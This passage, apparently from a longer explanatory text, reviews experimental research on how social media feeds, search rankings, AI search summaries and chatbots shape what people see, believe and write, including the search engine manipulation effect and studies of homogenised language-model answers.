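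Recommenders can also make people's choices less alike. Holtz's *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* describes an experiment on the streaming service Spotify in which personalised podcast recommendations increased listening. Each person's podcasts became less varied, but different people's podcasts became less alike. The recommendations also affected listening in parts of the app that the experiment had not changed. The effects on variety were the reverse of those in the film example, so an operator who checks only the variety each user sees could miss a problem with the films and overstate one with the podcasts.

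### Switching off the algorithm on Facebook and Instagram

Social media feeds are recommenders too, and researchers have tested whether they change political opinions. The largest project, a collaboration with Meta, took place on its platforms Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. According to Moody College of Communication's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*, Meta could reject a study design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons, and the academics had the final say over what they published.

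In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave a random group of Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed, with the newest posts first, instead of the usual algorithmic one. The study lasted three months and had more than 20,000 participants on each platform. People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources on both platforms, and fewer uncivil posts on Facebook. Their political knowledge, views on issues and *affective polarisation* (hostility towards supporters of the other party) did not change significantly.

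Other experiments from the project had similar results. One reduced posts from politically like-minded sources on Facebook by about a third for three months, and another removed posts that users had reshared. Neither changed people's political attitudes, as Andy Guess explained in Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*. *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (*Science Advances*, July 2026) reported an experiment that cut what participants saw from sources of repeated misinformation by about 70% for several months. It had no measurable effect on attitudes either. The average user had seen little from such sources in the first place.

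These null results are informative because the samples were large. The 2023 experiments make effects larger than about 0.03 standard deviations unlikely. If feelings towards the other party, on a scale from 0 to 100, have a standard deviation of 25, an effect of 0.03 standard deviations is less than one point.

Five social scientists raised concerns about the chronological-feed study in a letter to *Science* in September 2024, as *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) describes. During the experiment, Meta introduced 63 emergency "break-glass" changes to Facebook's algorithm, which Guess and colleagues had not reported. These changes altered the control group's feed. The chronological feed contained more untrustworthy content than the algorithmic feed at that time, but this may not be true of the algorithm Facebook normally uses. Meta assigned users to the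 two groups at random, so the study is still a fair test of the two feeds as they were in late 2020.

### Moving hostile posts on X

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024; final version published in *Science*, 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues targeted a particular kind of post instead of replacing the whole algorithm. Participants installed a browser extension that rearranged their feeds on X, formerly Twitter, so the researchers did not need the company's cooperation. A language model checked each political post for eight features, such as hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices, and flagged posts with at least four of them.

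The experiment had 1,256 participants and ran for ten days in the summer of 2024, with the feeds unchanged for the first three. One part moved flagged posts far down the feed, which reduced the number people saw by 91%. The other added flagged posts, which increased exposure to them by 23%. Participants rated how warmly they felt towards the other party from 0 to 100. Those who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.11 points warmer than their control group, and those who saw more were 2.48 points colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate each shift with roughly three years of the long-term change in American partisan hostility.

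The estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence intervals run from 0.15 to 4.06 points for the warming and from 0.17 to 4.79 for the cooling, so the true effects could be very small. During the week, participants who saw fewer hostile posts also reported less anger and sadness, and those who saw more reported more of both, but these differences had disappeared by the final survey.

Moving the posts had no significant effect on how much people used X, which is weak evidence that a platform could reduce hostility without losing much business. People who saw more hostile posts reposted 1.07% of what they saw, compared with 0.52% in their control group, but the experiment was too small to tell even this doubling from chance.

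The experiment also did not test whether X's own algorithm favours hostile posts. Political posts got more engagement than other posts, so an algorithm that promotes engaging content would probably promote politics. But hostile political posts did not get more engagement than moderate ones.

### Switching on the algorithm on X

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned active US users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. 4,965 people completed the study. About three-quarters had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand, so the researchers could measure the effect of switching the algorithm on as well as off.

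| | Used chronological feed, kept it | Used chronological feed, switched to algorithm | Used algorithm, kept it | Used algorithm, switched to chronological feed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prioritised issues that Republicans consider important | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Considered the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Did not view Ukraine's President Zelensky positively | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |

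Switching the algorithm on moved people's views in a conservative direction. On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.21. Switching it off had no significant effect, and the estimate of 0.02 was also in the conservative direction. Neither change affected which party people supported or how hostile they were to the other one.

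After seven weeks, the people who had switched to the algorithm gave much the same answers as those who had been using it all along. We would expect this if the algorithm had already influenced its regular users and the influence lasted, but it isn't proof, because the regular users were a different group of people.

Gauthier and colleagues found a likely reason the effect lasts. People who switched to the algorithmic feed started following more conservative activists, and anyone who follows an account keeps seeing its posts after switching the algorithm off. If these users had viewed the chronological feed at the end of the study, the share of posts from conservative accounts would have been nine percentage points higher than for people who had never switched.

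This could also explain the null results at Meta, since the Facebook and Instagram users had used the algorithm before the experiment switched it off. People who leave a platform altogether also stop seeing the accounts they follow there, and Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which deactivating Facebook did reduce political polarisation. However, people who use X's chronological feed have chosen it over the default, so they may respond differently to an algorithm for reasons the researchers could not measure. The shift also seems to have come mainly from Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to be sure.

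Some differences in what people saw were small. On average, 17.1% of posts in the algorithmic feed were conservative, compared with 14.6% in the chronological one, so a reviewer who read 100 posts from each would find only two or three more conservative posts in the algorithmic feed. Posts from news organisations fell much more, from 26.7% to 11.3%. For every 1,000 people who switched the algorithm on, about 55 more considered the Trump investigations unacceptable, but, as with the extra chicken dinners, nobody could identify which ones.

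### What short experiments can miss

All these experiments compared individuals on a platform that everyone else kept using. Suppose a feed had rewarded angry posts for ten years, and politicians and journalists had learned to write them. Someone who switched to a chronological feed for three months would still read what those people write and still have the same friends. If the algorithm had made everyone ten points colder towards the other party, nine through other people's behaviour and one through their own feed, the experiment would find an effect of at most one point, because the other nine would be present in both groups. This is a case of *interference*, in which one person's treatment affects another person's outcome.

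An effect could also build up too slowly for a short study to detect. If a feed increased hostility by 0.01 standard deviations a month, the total after three months would be 0.03, about the smallest effect the Meta studies could have found. After ten years it would be 1.2, which is very large.

But short experiments can also exaggerate effects. If people became 2.48 points colder for every week of additional hostile posts, they would move across the whole 100-point scale in less than a year. The effect Piccardi and colleagues found must therefore level off or fade, and a week's data can't show when.

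Some changes also affect a whole platform. Facebook's algorithm changes made news less visible between 2021 and 2024, according to *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025). An experiment that began afterwards could compare different feeds, but all its participants would already have experienced the change.

None of this is evidence that large hidden effects exist. An experiment that cannot detect a collective change will give the same null result whether or not the change occurred. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) argues that gradual harms get too little attention because they are hard to observe, but it also warns that a change in people who use a system does not prove that the system caused it.

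Lerman goes further and argues that political polarisation and worsening mental health among young people both stem from recommenders that learn from quick emotional reactions. Experiments support parts of this account, showing that small early leads grow and that hostile posts can make people colder towards the other party. But switching on X's algorithm did not increase polarisation over seven weeks, although we might expect an increase if feeds were a major cause. The effect could take longer or come mostly through other people, but no experiment has yet shown either.

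## How far can a search ranking move a population?

The experiments on Facebook and X each measured one change to a feed. An operator can choose from many possible changes, and the most powerful may be one that nobody has tested. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, proposed a way to measure this. *Performative power* is the largest average change in a population that an operator could cause by changing its algorithm:

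*P* = sup over *f* in *F* of (1/|*U*|) Σ E[dist(*z*(*u*), *z*(*u*, *f*))]

*U* is the population, |*U*| is its size, and Σ sums over each person *u*. *F* is the set of changes the operator could make, and *f* is one of them. *z*(*u*) is whatever the investigator wants to track about a person under the current algorithm, such as minutes of video watched, and *z*(*u*, *f*) is the same quantity after the change *f*. The function dist measures how far apart these two values are, E averages over chance, and sup takes the largest result over all changes in *F*.

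Suppose four people use a search engine, and we track how many minutes a week they spend on a sports site. The operator could rank the site higher for all four, or higher for the two biggest fans and lower for the other two.

| | Now | Higher for everyone | Higher for fans, lower for others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 10 | 14 | 4 |
| Ben | 20 | 24 | 14 |
| Cleo | 30 | 34 | 36 |
| Dan | 40 | 44 | 46 |
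| Total | 100 | 116 | 100 |
| Average change per person | | 4 | 6 |

If these are the only options, the performative power is 6 minutes. The change that moves people most leaves the site's total at 100, so the owner would see no difference in the weekly figures.

The measured value of performative power depends on which changes, people and outcomes the investigator includes. It measures power rather than harm, since an operator might never use its power or might use it to benefit people. Hardt and colleagues found that personalisation increases performative power in their model, while competition reduces it. It can fall to zero when two firms offer interchangeable services.

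### A lower bound from a single swap

No investigator can try every possible ranking. But because *P* is the largest effect, the effect of any one change is a lower bound on it. Hardt and colleagues use the simplest change, which is to swap the top two items for everybody. The *position effect* is how much this changes the average probability that people choose the item that used to be first. The argument is:

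1. The platform gives each item a score and shows the two highest, in order. A small adjustment to the scores could swap them for every user, so the swap is one of the changes in *F*.
2. *P* is therefore at least as large as the average change that the swap causes.
3. The change for each person is the sum of the changes in their probability of choosing each item, so it is at least as large as the change for the item that was first.
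4. Averaged over everyone, the change for that one item is at least the position effect.

Suppose people click item A 40% of the time when it is ranked first, click item B 20% of the time when it is second, and otherwise click nothing. After the two items are swapped, the figures are 25% for A, 33% for B and 42% for nothing. The position effect is 15 percentage points, but the absolute changes in the three figures add up to 30, so the bound is conservative.

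Hardt and colleagues applied this to a 2015 study of search advertising by Sridhar Narayanan and Kirthi Kalyanam, who compared ads that narrowly won the first slot with ads that narrowly missed it. Being first instead of second added 0.0048 clicks each time an ad appeared, or 4,800 clicks per million appearances. Ads in the second slot averaged 0.0233 clicks per appearance, so this is an increase of about 21%.

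The step from one viewer to the whole population assumes no interference between viewers. This assumption is plausible for most ads, but it would have failed in MusicLab, where participants could see what others had downloaded. If people recommend what they click on to their friends, a swap for everyone could have a larger effect than the bound suggests. If the advertiser's stock runs out, the effect on sales could be smaller.

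### Rearranging Google's results

Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured position effects on real searches. They used a browser extension, as Piccardi and colleagues did on X, to rearrange the results page in about 40 milliseconds, before the user saw it. For each search, the extension randomly chose one of seven versions of the page. One was the original, and three swapped two of the top three results. The other three hid shopping boxes or both boxes and ads, and one of these also swapped the top two results. The extension never added or rewrote anything, and a repeated search got the same version.

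Between September 2023 and January 2024, 85 people made 56,971 clicks with the extension installed, almost 99% of them on Google. When the first result moved to second place, its share of clicks fell from 43% to 24%, a loss of 44%. When it moved to third place, it lost 27 percentage points, or well over half its clicks. The second result lost 39% of its clicks when it swapped with the third.

Whichever result was at the top got the most clicks. However, the result Google had ranked first got more clicks in that position than the results it had ranked second or third, so people were responding to relevance as well as position.

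Shopping boxes took 22% of clicks on the pages where they appeared. On those pages, the first result lost 66% of its clicks when it dropped one place and also competed with ads and boxes. This estimate is less certain than the others because only 3.2% of the recorded events involved a shopping box, leaving fewer than 2,000 clicks across the seven versions.

The researchers recruited participants by contacting them personally or by email, so the sample does not represent search users in general. But Mendler-Dünner and colleagues note that the European Commission reported a similar effect in the UK for a drop of two places.

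The Commission was interested because of its case against Google Shopping. In 2017 it fined Google €2.42 billion for pushing rival price-comparison services down the results while showing its own in a prominent box, and the EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues show how their measurements can be used to estimate the effect on one such rival. Suppose 80% of its visitors come from Google, and 70% of those arrive when it is one of the top two results. If it loses about 53% of those clicks when it is demoted and ads and boxes are added (a cautious figure, below the 66% for the top result), Google can redirect 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.53, or about 30%, of the site's traffic.

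Nobody in an initial test seemed to notice the rearranged pages, and a reviewer who saw one would probably have approved it, since the second-best result is usually a reasonable first result. But an operator can change the rankings only so much before people notice. During the Google Shopping investigation, an experiment on Bing with larger changes had to stop after a week because the results had become too poor for users.

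### From clicks to votes

People can click on a page without believing it. In 2015, Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson published a paper with five experiments on whether rankings also change votes, and they called the result the *search engine manipulation effect*. Epstein (2023) later included the paper in testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee.

In the first four experiments, Americans chose between Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott, the candidates for prime minister in Australia's 2010 election. Participants read a short introduction to both, said whom they would vote for, researched the candidates on a mock search engine, and then chose again. Everyone had access to the same 30 web pages. One group saw the most pro-Gillard pages first, another saw the most pro-Abbott pages first, and a control group saw pages that alternated between the two. In some experiments, the researchers disguised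 the bias by moving one page that favoured the other candidate into third or fourth place.

The fifth experiment took place among undecided voters during India's 2014 election. Each group saw a ranking that favoured one of the three candidates.

Epstein and Robertson measured the effect as the percentage increase in votes for the favoured candidate, combining the biased groups. In the first experiment, votes for Gillard rose from 8 to 22 in the group that saw her pages first, and votes for Abbott rose from 23 to 24 in the group that saw his first. The combined total rose from 31 to 46, an increase of 48.4%. The last column below gives the same gains as a share of everyone in the biased groups.

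| Participants | Votes for favoured candidate, before and after | Reported effect | Gain as a share of participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 102 people in one US city | 31, then 46 | 48.4% | 22% |
| 102, with a page for the other candidate in fourth place | 30, then 49 | 63.3% | 28% |
| 102, with a page for the other candidate in third place | 30, then 41 | 36.7% | 16% |
| 2,100 people across the US, same disguise | 701, then 961 | 37.1% | 19% |
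| 2,150 undecided voters in India | 728, then 805 | 10.6% | 4% |

Few participants seemed to notice the bias. Nobody did in the third experiment, and only 0.5% did in India. These figures are probably too low, because the researchers wanted to avoid suggesting bias and so asked only whether anything about the results had bothered people.

### How many people changed their minds

Zweig, in *Watching the watchers*, objects that the reported percentages add together shifts towards opposing candidates, although a real search engine could favour only one of them at a time. With three candidates, the measure can exceed 100%. Zweig calculates that the rankings in India moved between 2% and 4% of voters, depending on the candidate.

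Two larger figures have circulated widely. One is the claim that rankings can shift 20% of undecided voters, which Zweig traces to a version of the Indian result that leaves out people who moved away from the favoured candidate. The other is 80%, the effect among moderate Republicans in the large US experiment. Zweig points out that researchers who check enough small groups are likely to find a very high number in one of them by chance.

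The large US experiment still shows a substantial effect when we compare the groups directly. Before searching, 45% to 48% of each group chose Gillard. Afterwards, 70% of people who saw the pro-Gillard ranking chose her, compared with 54% of the control group, who saw balanced results, and 33% of those who saw the pro-Abbott ranking. This comparison does not depend on the disputed measure, and it accounts for the control group's own shift towards Gillard.

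Epstein and Robertson used their measure to estimate the largest winning margin that a search engine could overturn in a two-candidate race. They multiplied the proportion of voters who are online by the proportion of those who are undecided and by the measured effect. If 80% of voters are online, 10% of those are undecided and the effect is 25%, the margin is 2% of the electorate.

Zweig is right that they misdescribe the effect in this formula as the proportion of undecided voters who can be swayed. But the formula gives the right margin if the undecided voters start out evenly split. For example, if 80 of 1,000 voters are online and undecided, with 40 favouring each candidate, a 25% increase brings the candidate the ranking favours from 40 votes to 50 and leaves the other with 30. Only ten of the 80, or one in eight, have changed their minds, but the gap is 20 votes because each switch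 takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other.

The size of the effect is the weaker part of the estimate. Using the 10.6% from India lowers the margin to about 0.85%, and Epstein and Robertson say it could be up to a quarter lower in a race with three candidates. A margin that small would still decide some elections if the ranking reached every undecided voter online and the effect lasted until they voted.

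### Warnings and other topics

In *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2017) repeated the experiment with 3,600 people, most of them American, who chose between David Cameron and Ed Miliband, candidates in the 2015 British election. The effect was 39.0% on the original measure, close to the 37.1% in the earlier US experiment.

In tests of warnings, a banner that said which candidate the ranking favoured reduced the effect to 22.1%. Adding a label to each result to show which candidate it supported reduced the effect further, to 13.8%, and people also looked at more of the lower results. Only alternating the results between the two candidates prevented the effect altogether. Alternation is a natural rule for an election, but it would be a bad one for a question with one right answer, such as whether to mix bleach with ammonia.

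Among people who received no warning, the 8% who showed signs of noticing the bias moved by 67.9%, compared with 36.8% for the others. Epstein and Robertson had seen a similar pattern in 2015, and suggested that people trust search engines so much that they take a one-sided ranking as evidence that the favored candidate is better. Among people shown the simple banner, those who noticed the bias moved slightly less than those who did not.

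Epstein and Li (2024), in *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, tested three topics unrelated to candidates on 1,137 participants who said they had no strong beliefs about them. The effect was 25.0% for whether artificial intelligence is useful or dangerous, 30.9% for fracking, and 17.8% for whether people are born gay. On artificial intelligence, the favoured side gained 31 of the 246 people who saw biased results, or about one in eight. The researchers collected those data in March 2016, when the subject was much less familiar to most people than it is now.

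### Mock elections and real ones

All these experiments used a mock search engine and asked for opinions immediately afterwards. In the British experiment, participants could not change the search query. In ordinary life, people choose what to search for, often look up something specific, and may never do fifteen minutes of research on a candidate. Epstein and Robertson acknowledge that the effect may be temporary, since opinions that change in a laboratory sometimes change back within hours.

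Most participants also had little reason to resist the ranking's influence. On a scale from 1 to 10, Americans in the large experiment rated their familiarity with the Australian candidates at 1.9 on average. Indian voters rated their familiarity with the eventual winner, Narendra Modi, at 8.5, and the ranking had a much smaller effect on them. The two studies differed in other ways, but within the US experiment, too, people who knew more about the candidates shifted about half as much as those who knew less.

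Real voters also hear from friends, newspapers and the campaigns themselves. Epstein and Robertson partly tested this, because the Indian voters were in the middle of a campaign. They also argue that repeated searches would strengthen the effect. *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)* offers some support, reporting that repeated exposure to content with the same bias had an additive effect in simulations of Google, X and the voice assistant Alexa. *The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)* argues that nobody can counteract an algorithm that a dominant company controls. A rival candidate cannot buy a different ranking, as they could buy a television advert to answer someone else's, but they can still reach voters in other ways. A simulation without those other sources cannot show how much of the effect would survive.

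The experiments show what a biased ranking can do to people with weak opinions, but not that any real search engine favours a candidate. *Novelty in News Search*, which reviews audits of real search engines, mentions evidence of a modest left-wing lean in Google's results. It also says that worries about personalised results creating filter bubbles seem overstated, because search engines can increase the variety of news sources people read.

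### What people choose from what they see

To measure how much a real ranking contributes to what people read, researchers need to know both what it showed and what people clicked. Surveys are a poor guide because, as *Ideological self-selection in online news exposure* notes, people tend to exaggerate how much news they read.

Robertson, Epstein's co-author in 2015, later led a study that recorded both the news sources Google showed people and the ones they visited. For *Users choose to engage with more partisan news than they are exposed to on Google Search* (*Nature*, 2023), Robertson, Green and colleagues used browser extensions to follow volunteers during the US elections of 2018 and 2020. In both years, the sources people visited were more in line with their own party, and more often unreliable, than the sources Google had shown them, both in the results they clicked on and in their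 browsing as a whole. The researchers concluded that people read such news mainly because of their own choices rather than Google's selection.

This is consistent with the experiments on position. Suppose two of the ten results on a page are partisan and people click one of those two half the time, so they choose partisan news much more often than Google shows it. If Google moved both results to the bottom of the page, their share of clicks might fall from 50% to 30%. That would be a large effect of ranking, but 30% is still more than the 20% of results that are partisan. The *Nature* study compares what people chose with what they saw under the existing algorithm, while performative power concerns what would happen if the algorithm changed.

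The people also differed in how firm their opinions were. A committed voter searching for a favourite news site will probably find it in any sensible ranking. Someone who searches for "fracking" with no opinion about it has much less to guide their choice, so the order of the results may matter more.

### When a summary comes before the results

Search engines increasingly answer questions with a summary written by a language model above the usual links, which gives users one text rather than several pages to choose from. In *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, Epstein, Lee and colleagues (2022) studied earlier forms of such answers with 1,736 Americans. Some saw an answer box above the search results, and others heard a spoken reply from a voice assistant. They concluded that such answers strongly influence opinions and votes, although participants were again making a simulated choice between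 Australian candidates.

For *Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears in the results* (2025), the Pew Research Center analysed the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. About 18% of their Google searches that month produced an AI summary. People clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits to a page with a summary, compared with 15% of visits to a page without one. They clicked on a link inside the summary in only 1% of visits. They stopped browsing after 26% of visits to a page with a summary, compared with 16% of visits to a page without one.

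If summaries caused the whole difference, every 1,000 searches with a summary would send about 60 fewer clicks to other websites. But summaries were much more common for long searches and for questions, and someone who asks a simple question may need only a sentence from the results page even without a summary. A browser extension that hid summaries from randomly chosen users, as Mendler-Dünner and colleagues hid the shopping boxes, could separate the effect of the summary from that of the question.

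The summaries drew on some of the same websites as the ordinary results. Wikipedia, YouTube and Reddit together made up 15% of the sources cited in the summaries and 17% of the ordinary results. Government websites were more common in the summaries, at 6% of the links compared with 2% in the ordinary results. But people rarely followed the links in the summaries, so a government website could supply much of what the public reads on a subject and get very few visitors from it. Counting clicks worked well for measuring the power of a ranking, but it would miss most of this influence.

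## Do people who consult the same chatbot become more alike?

An AI summary puts one text in front of several web pages, and a chatbot often replaces the search altogether. If millions of people get their text from the same few models, what they write and think could become less varied, which researchers call *homogenisation*. Discussions of it often run together three claims:

- One model gives similar answers to everyone who asks the same thing.
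- Models from different companies give answers that resemble each other's.
- The people who use these models become more alike.

Researchers can test the two claims about models without involving users. To test the claim about people, they need to compare what people write or decide when they use a chatbot with what they would have written or decided without one. The claim about people does not follow from the claims about models, because users can reject or rewrite what a model gives them.

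### How alike the answers are

For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected about 26,000 real chatbot requests with no single right answer, such as requests for slogans, stories and ideas. They picked 100 and sent each one 50 times to more than 70 language models.

The researchers compared the answers using *embeddings*, which are lists of numbers that a model computes from texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Two identical texts have a similarity of 1, and two unrelated texts have a similarity close to 0. In 79% of cases, one model's 50 answers to a request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers to different requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

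Different models' answers were nearly as close, with average similarities from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked to describe a collection of iPhone cases, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two versions of the model Qwen wrote identical mottos for a social media page about success. When 25 models were asked for a metaphor about time, most answers compared it to a river, and a smaller group to a weaver.

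Training may be part of the cause. Many developers use a *reward model*, which scores answers so that training can favour the better ones. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each of several hundred answers, and found that reward models' scores matched the human ratings less well when people considered the answers about equally good. Training on such scores could push a model towards one of several answers that people like equally.

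### Compared with what?

Two answers to the same request share a subject and usually a format, even when their ideas differ. This makes a similarity of 0.8 less striking than it looks next to 0.1, which comes from unrelated pairs such as a blurb for an invented religion and an explanation of what would happen if the air contained twice as much oxygen.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, used a more demanding baseline. They took answers from 43 of the original models and compared pairs of answers that met the same request with different ideas, such as one metaphor about a river and another about a thief who steals hours. They sorted the answers by idea twice, once with a language model that read the text and once by grouping the embeddings.

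| Pairs of answers | Median similarity | Share above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Different requests | 0.11 | 0.05% |
| Same request, different ideas (sorted by a language model) | 0.70 | 20% |
| Same request, different ideas (sorted by embedding) | 0.72 | 32% |

Jiang and colleagues found that 61% of pairs of answers to the same request had a similarity score above 0.8, even with a setting meant to make answers more varied. That is still two to three times the share in the stricter comparison, so some excess similarity remains.

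The baseline makes a large difference to how we read one number. In a new set of answers from 15 models, Schaeffer and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.805 within each model. On a scale that starts at 0.11 and ends at 1, that is 78% of the way to identical. If the scale starts at 0.70, it is only 35% of the way. (The comparison is rough, because the figures come from different requests.)

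Neither baseline shows whether the models are less varied than people. If you ask 50 people to complete the phrase "as busy as a", most will probably say "bee". People have also long compared time to a river, a habit Schaeffer and colleagues trace to the Greek philosopher Heraclitus. Suppose 100 people ask a chatbot for a metaphor for time, it suggests a river to 80 of them, and everyone accepts the suggestion they get. If 80 would have chosen a river without help, the total stays the same, but if only 40 would have, it rises by 40.

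Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot, but suspected that language models had written most of them. Without a human comparison, the dispute has the same weakness as attempts to measure how independent models are of one another. In those attempts, the choice of null model can make most of the excess agreement disappear.

### One dominant idea

Embeddings can also obscure what the answers say, so Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model record what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 new answers and in 90.2% of the 2,150 original ones. Two of the original answers drawn at random would both mention a river about 81% of the time.

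This count contradicts the description of two clusters in *Artificial Hivemind*, since weaving appeared in only 3.3% of the original answers. The rest made many different, rarer comparisons. But one idea in 90% of answers is hardly more reassuring about homogenisation than two ideas of similar size. A better objection is that time was an unusually favourable example, since it was one of the least varied of the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tested, which included love, travel and the internet.

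They also questioned a count of how many models contribute to the most similar answers. Jiang and colleagues pooled 50 answers from each of 25 models and found that the 50 most similar answers came from about eight models on average. The 50 would all come from one model if every model had its own distinct way of answering, and from about 22 if the models were interchangeable. Eight is closer to one than to 22, but nobody knows what number 25 varied human writers would produce.

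The practical disagreement was about the remedy. Schaeffer and colleagues quote *Artificial Hivemind* as calling for solutions in training, because a different way of sampling answers had not helped much, but they showed that changing the prompt can help. When they told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, the embeddings varied in more than three times as many directions, by one measure. Among answers that could be sorted by idea, the share with the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%.

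The number of distinct ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance, and more answers became impossible to sort. Schaeffer and colleagues did not test whether the answers were good. Giving everyone the same instruction to be original may also lead the answers to gather around the next most obvious choice, as when one model's random numbers moved from 42 to 37.

The two papers now agree more than their titles suggest. The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* describes the comparison with unrelated requests as only a reference for scale, and treats training as one part of a broader solution. Schaeffer and colleagues found about the same similarity among responses from the same model in a set that included Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the pattern persisted into early 2026.

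### Counting claims

For many questions, the variety of the information matters more than the variety of the wording. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, measured this for 27 systems and 155 topics, from nuclear weapons to K-pop. Their procedure was:

1. Put 200 differently worded requests about each topic to each system.
2. Use a language model to split the answers into separate factual claims, which produced about 70 million.
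3. Group the claims that mean the same thing.
4. Calculate the diversity of the groups as exp(−Σ *p* ln *p*), where *p* is each group's share of the claims.

The last step converts entropy, the measure used earlier for passwords, into the number of equally common claims that would have the same entropy. If half of a system's claims make one point and a quarter make each of two others, the diversity is 2.83. Three equally common points would give 3. Larger samples tend to turn up more rare claims, so the researchers also trimmed the samples to make them comparable.

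GPT-5, the most diverse system, scored 2,621 on average, about 16% less than the 3,110 scored by the top 40 pages from a Google search. (The press release, University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026), mistakenly describes GPT-5's answers as at least 18.7% less varied. The search score was 18.7% higher than GPT-5's.) Wright and colleagues consider the gap a minimum because of how they trimmed the search results.

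Newer models made more varied claims than older ones in every family except Qwen, with the largest gains in GPT-5 and Google's Gemma 3. The newest models in the study date from 2025, so later ones may have narrowed or closed the gap.

Letting models look up web pages before answering also made their claims more varied. Wright and colleagues warn that this benefit could vanish if language models write more and more of those pages, creating a feedback loop. The pages came from a US search, and variety increased more for topics about the United States than for topics about many other countries. In a separate comparison with Wikipedia, the models' claims matched the English articles better than the local-language ones for five of eight countries, and did not clearly match the local-language articles better for any. Someone who asks in English about another country's history will therefore tend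 to get the version that English speakers have written.

The comparison probably overstates the variety people get from search, because almost nobody reads 40 pages. In the experiment that rearranged Google's results, the first result got 43% of clicks. If most readers of a topic open the same page, they encounter much less variety than the search offers. A study of what people read would have to weight each page by how many people read it.

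More variety is not always better, since a false claim raises a diversity score as much as a true one. But *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* argues that even a correct answer can narrow people's access to knowledge if a model always offers the same framing or explanation when others are equally valid. For example, a million students who ask about the causes of the First World War could reasonably get several different accounts.

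### What happens to people's own work

An experiment can supply a human baseline by having some people work without AI. The best-known example is Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser's *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (2024). People who got ideas from AI wrote more creative stories than people who didn't, but their stories were also more alike. A writer who looked only at their own story would see the improvement but not the loss of variety.

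*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (Burtch, 2026) reviews this and later research. Other experiments found that people's ideas became more similar when they had a model's help. Since the release of ChatGPT, writing style has also become less varied across social media, news and scientific papers. But on a large digital art platform, AI image generators reduced some kinds of variety and increased others. And in a recent experiment, ChatGPT polished students' solutions without narrowing the range of their ideas.

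Burtch argues that some of these differences arise because two texts can share wording without sharing ideas, and few studies measure the two separately. Measuring them separately is easier with computer code. Burtch analysed 61,565 programs that people submitted between 2019 and mid-2026 to 285 contests on Kaggle, a site where competitors build prediction models for the same task.

The convergence is clear in the choice of *seed*, a starting number that lets someone else reproduce a program's random choices. Almost any seed will do, but programmers have long favoured 42, a joke from Douglas Adams's novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, about 42% of the submissions with a seed used 42. By May 2026, 91.9% did. The share rose by about 0.3 percentage points a month before ChatGPT and by about 1.2 afterwards.

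No reviewer would object to a random seed of 42. But a program can do well with one seed by luck, and people who test it with the same seed on the same data will get the same lucky result. If they used different seeds, the fluke would be easier to notice.

Burtch then compared whole programs within each contest, using one measure for the literal text of the code and another for its approach to the problem. The text became more alike after ChatGPT's release. Variable names and routine steps, such as loading data and drawing charts, converged most, but the choice of machine-learning algorithm did not converge. The text also became more alike among competitors who had been on Kaggle before ChatGPT, so an influx of new users who relied on AI can't explain the change.

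Burtch found no clear convergence in approach, but the evidence does not rule it out. The average distance between programs' approaches fell by an estimated 0.0007 a month, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 0.0021 to a rise of 0.0006. Contests with more AI-written comments also had somewhat more similar approaches. Another measure, of how many independent directions the approaches covered, showed no sign of a decline.

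Most of this evidence is observational, but Burtch suggests a plausible reason for the pattern. A programmer may tell an assistant which algorithm to use but not mention the random seed. People's work then becomes more alike in the choices they leave to the model, but stays varied in the ones they make themselves. Kaggle competitors also have a strong reason to keep control of their approach, since they are trying to beat one another. Someone who just wants a bug fixed, or a name for an invoicing app, may leave the whole idea to the model.

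### One assistant for everyone or one each

A model that adapted to each user might preserve more variety. Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, examined this mathematically. In their model, a writer's style gradually settles at a mixture of the style they prefer and the assistant's style:

final style = (1 − λ) × preferred style + λ × assistant's style

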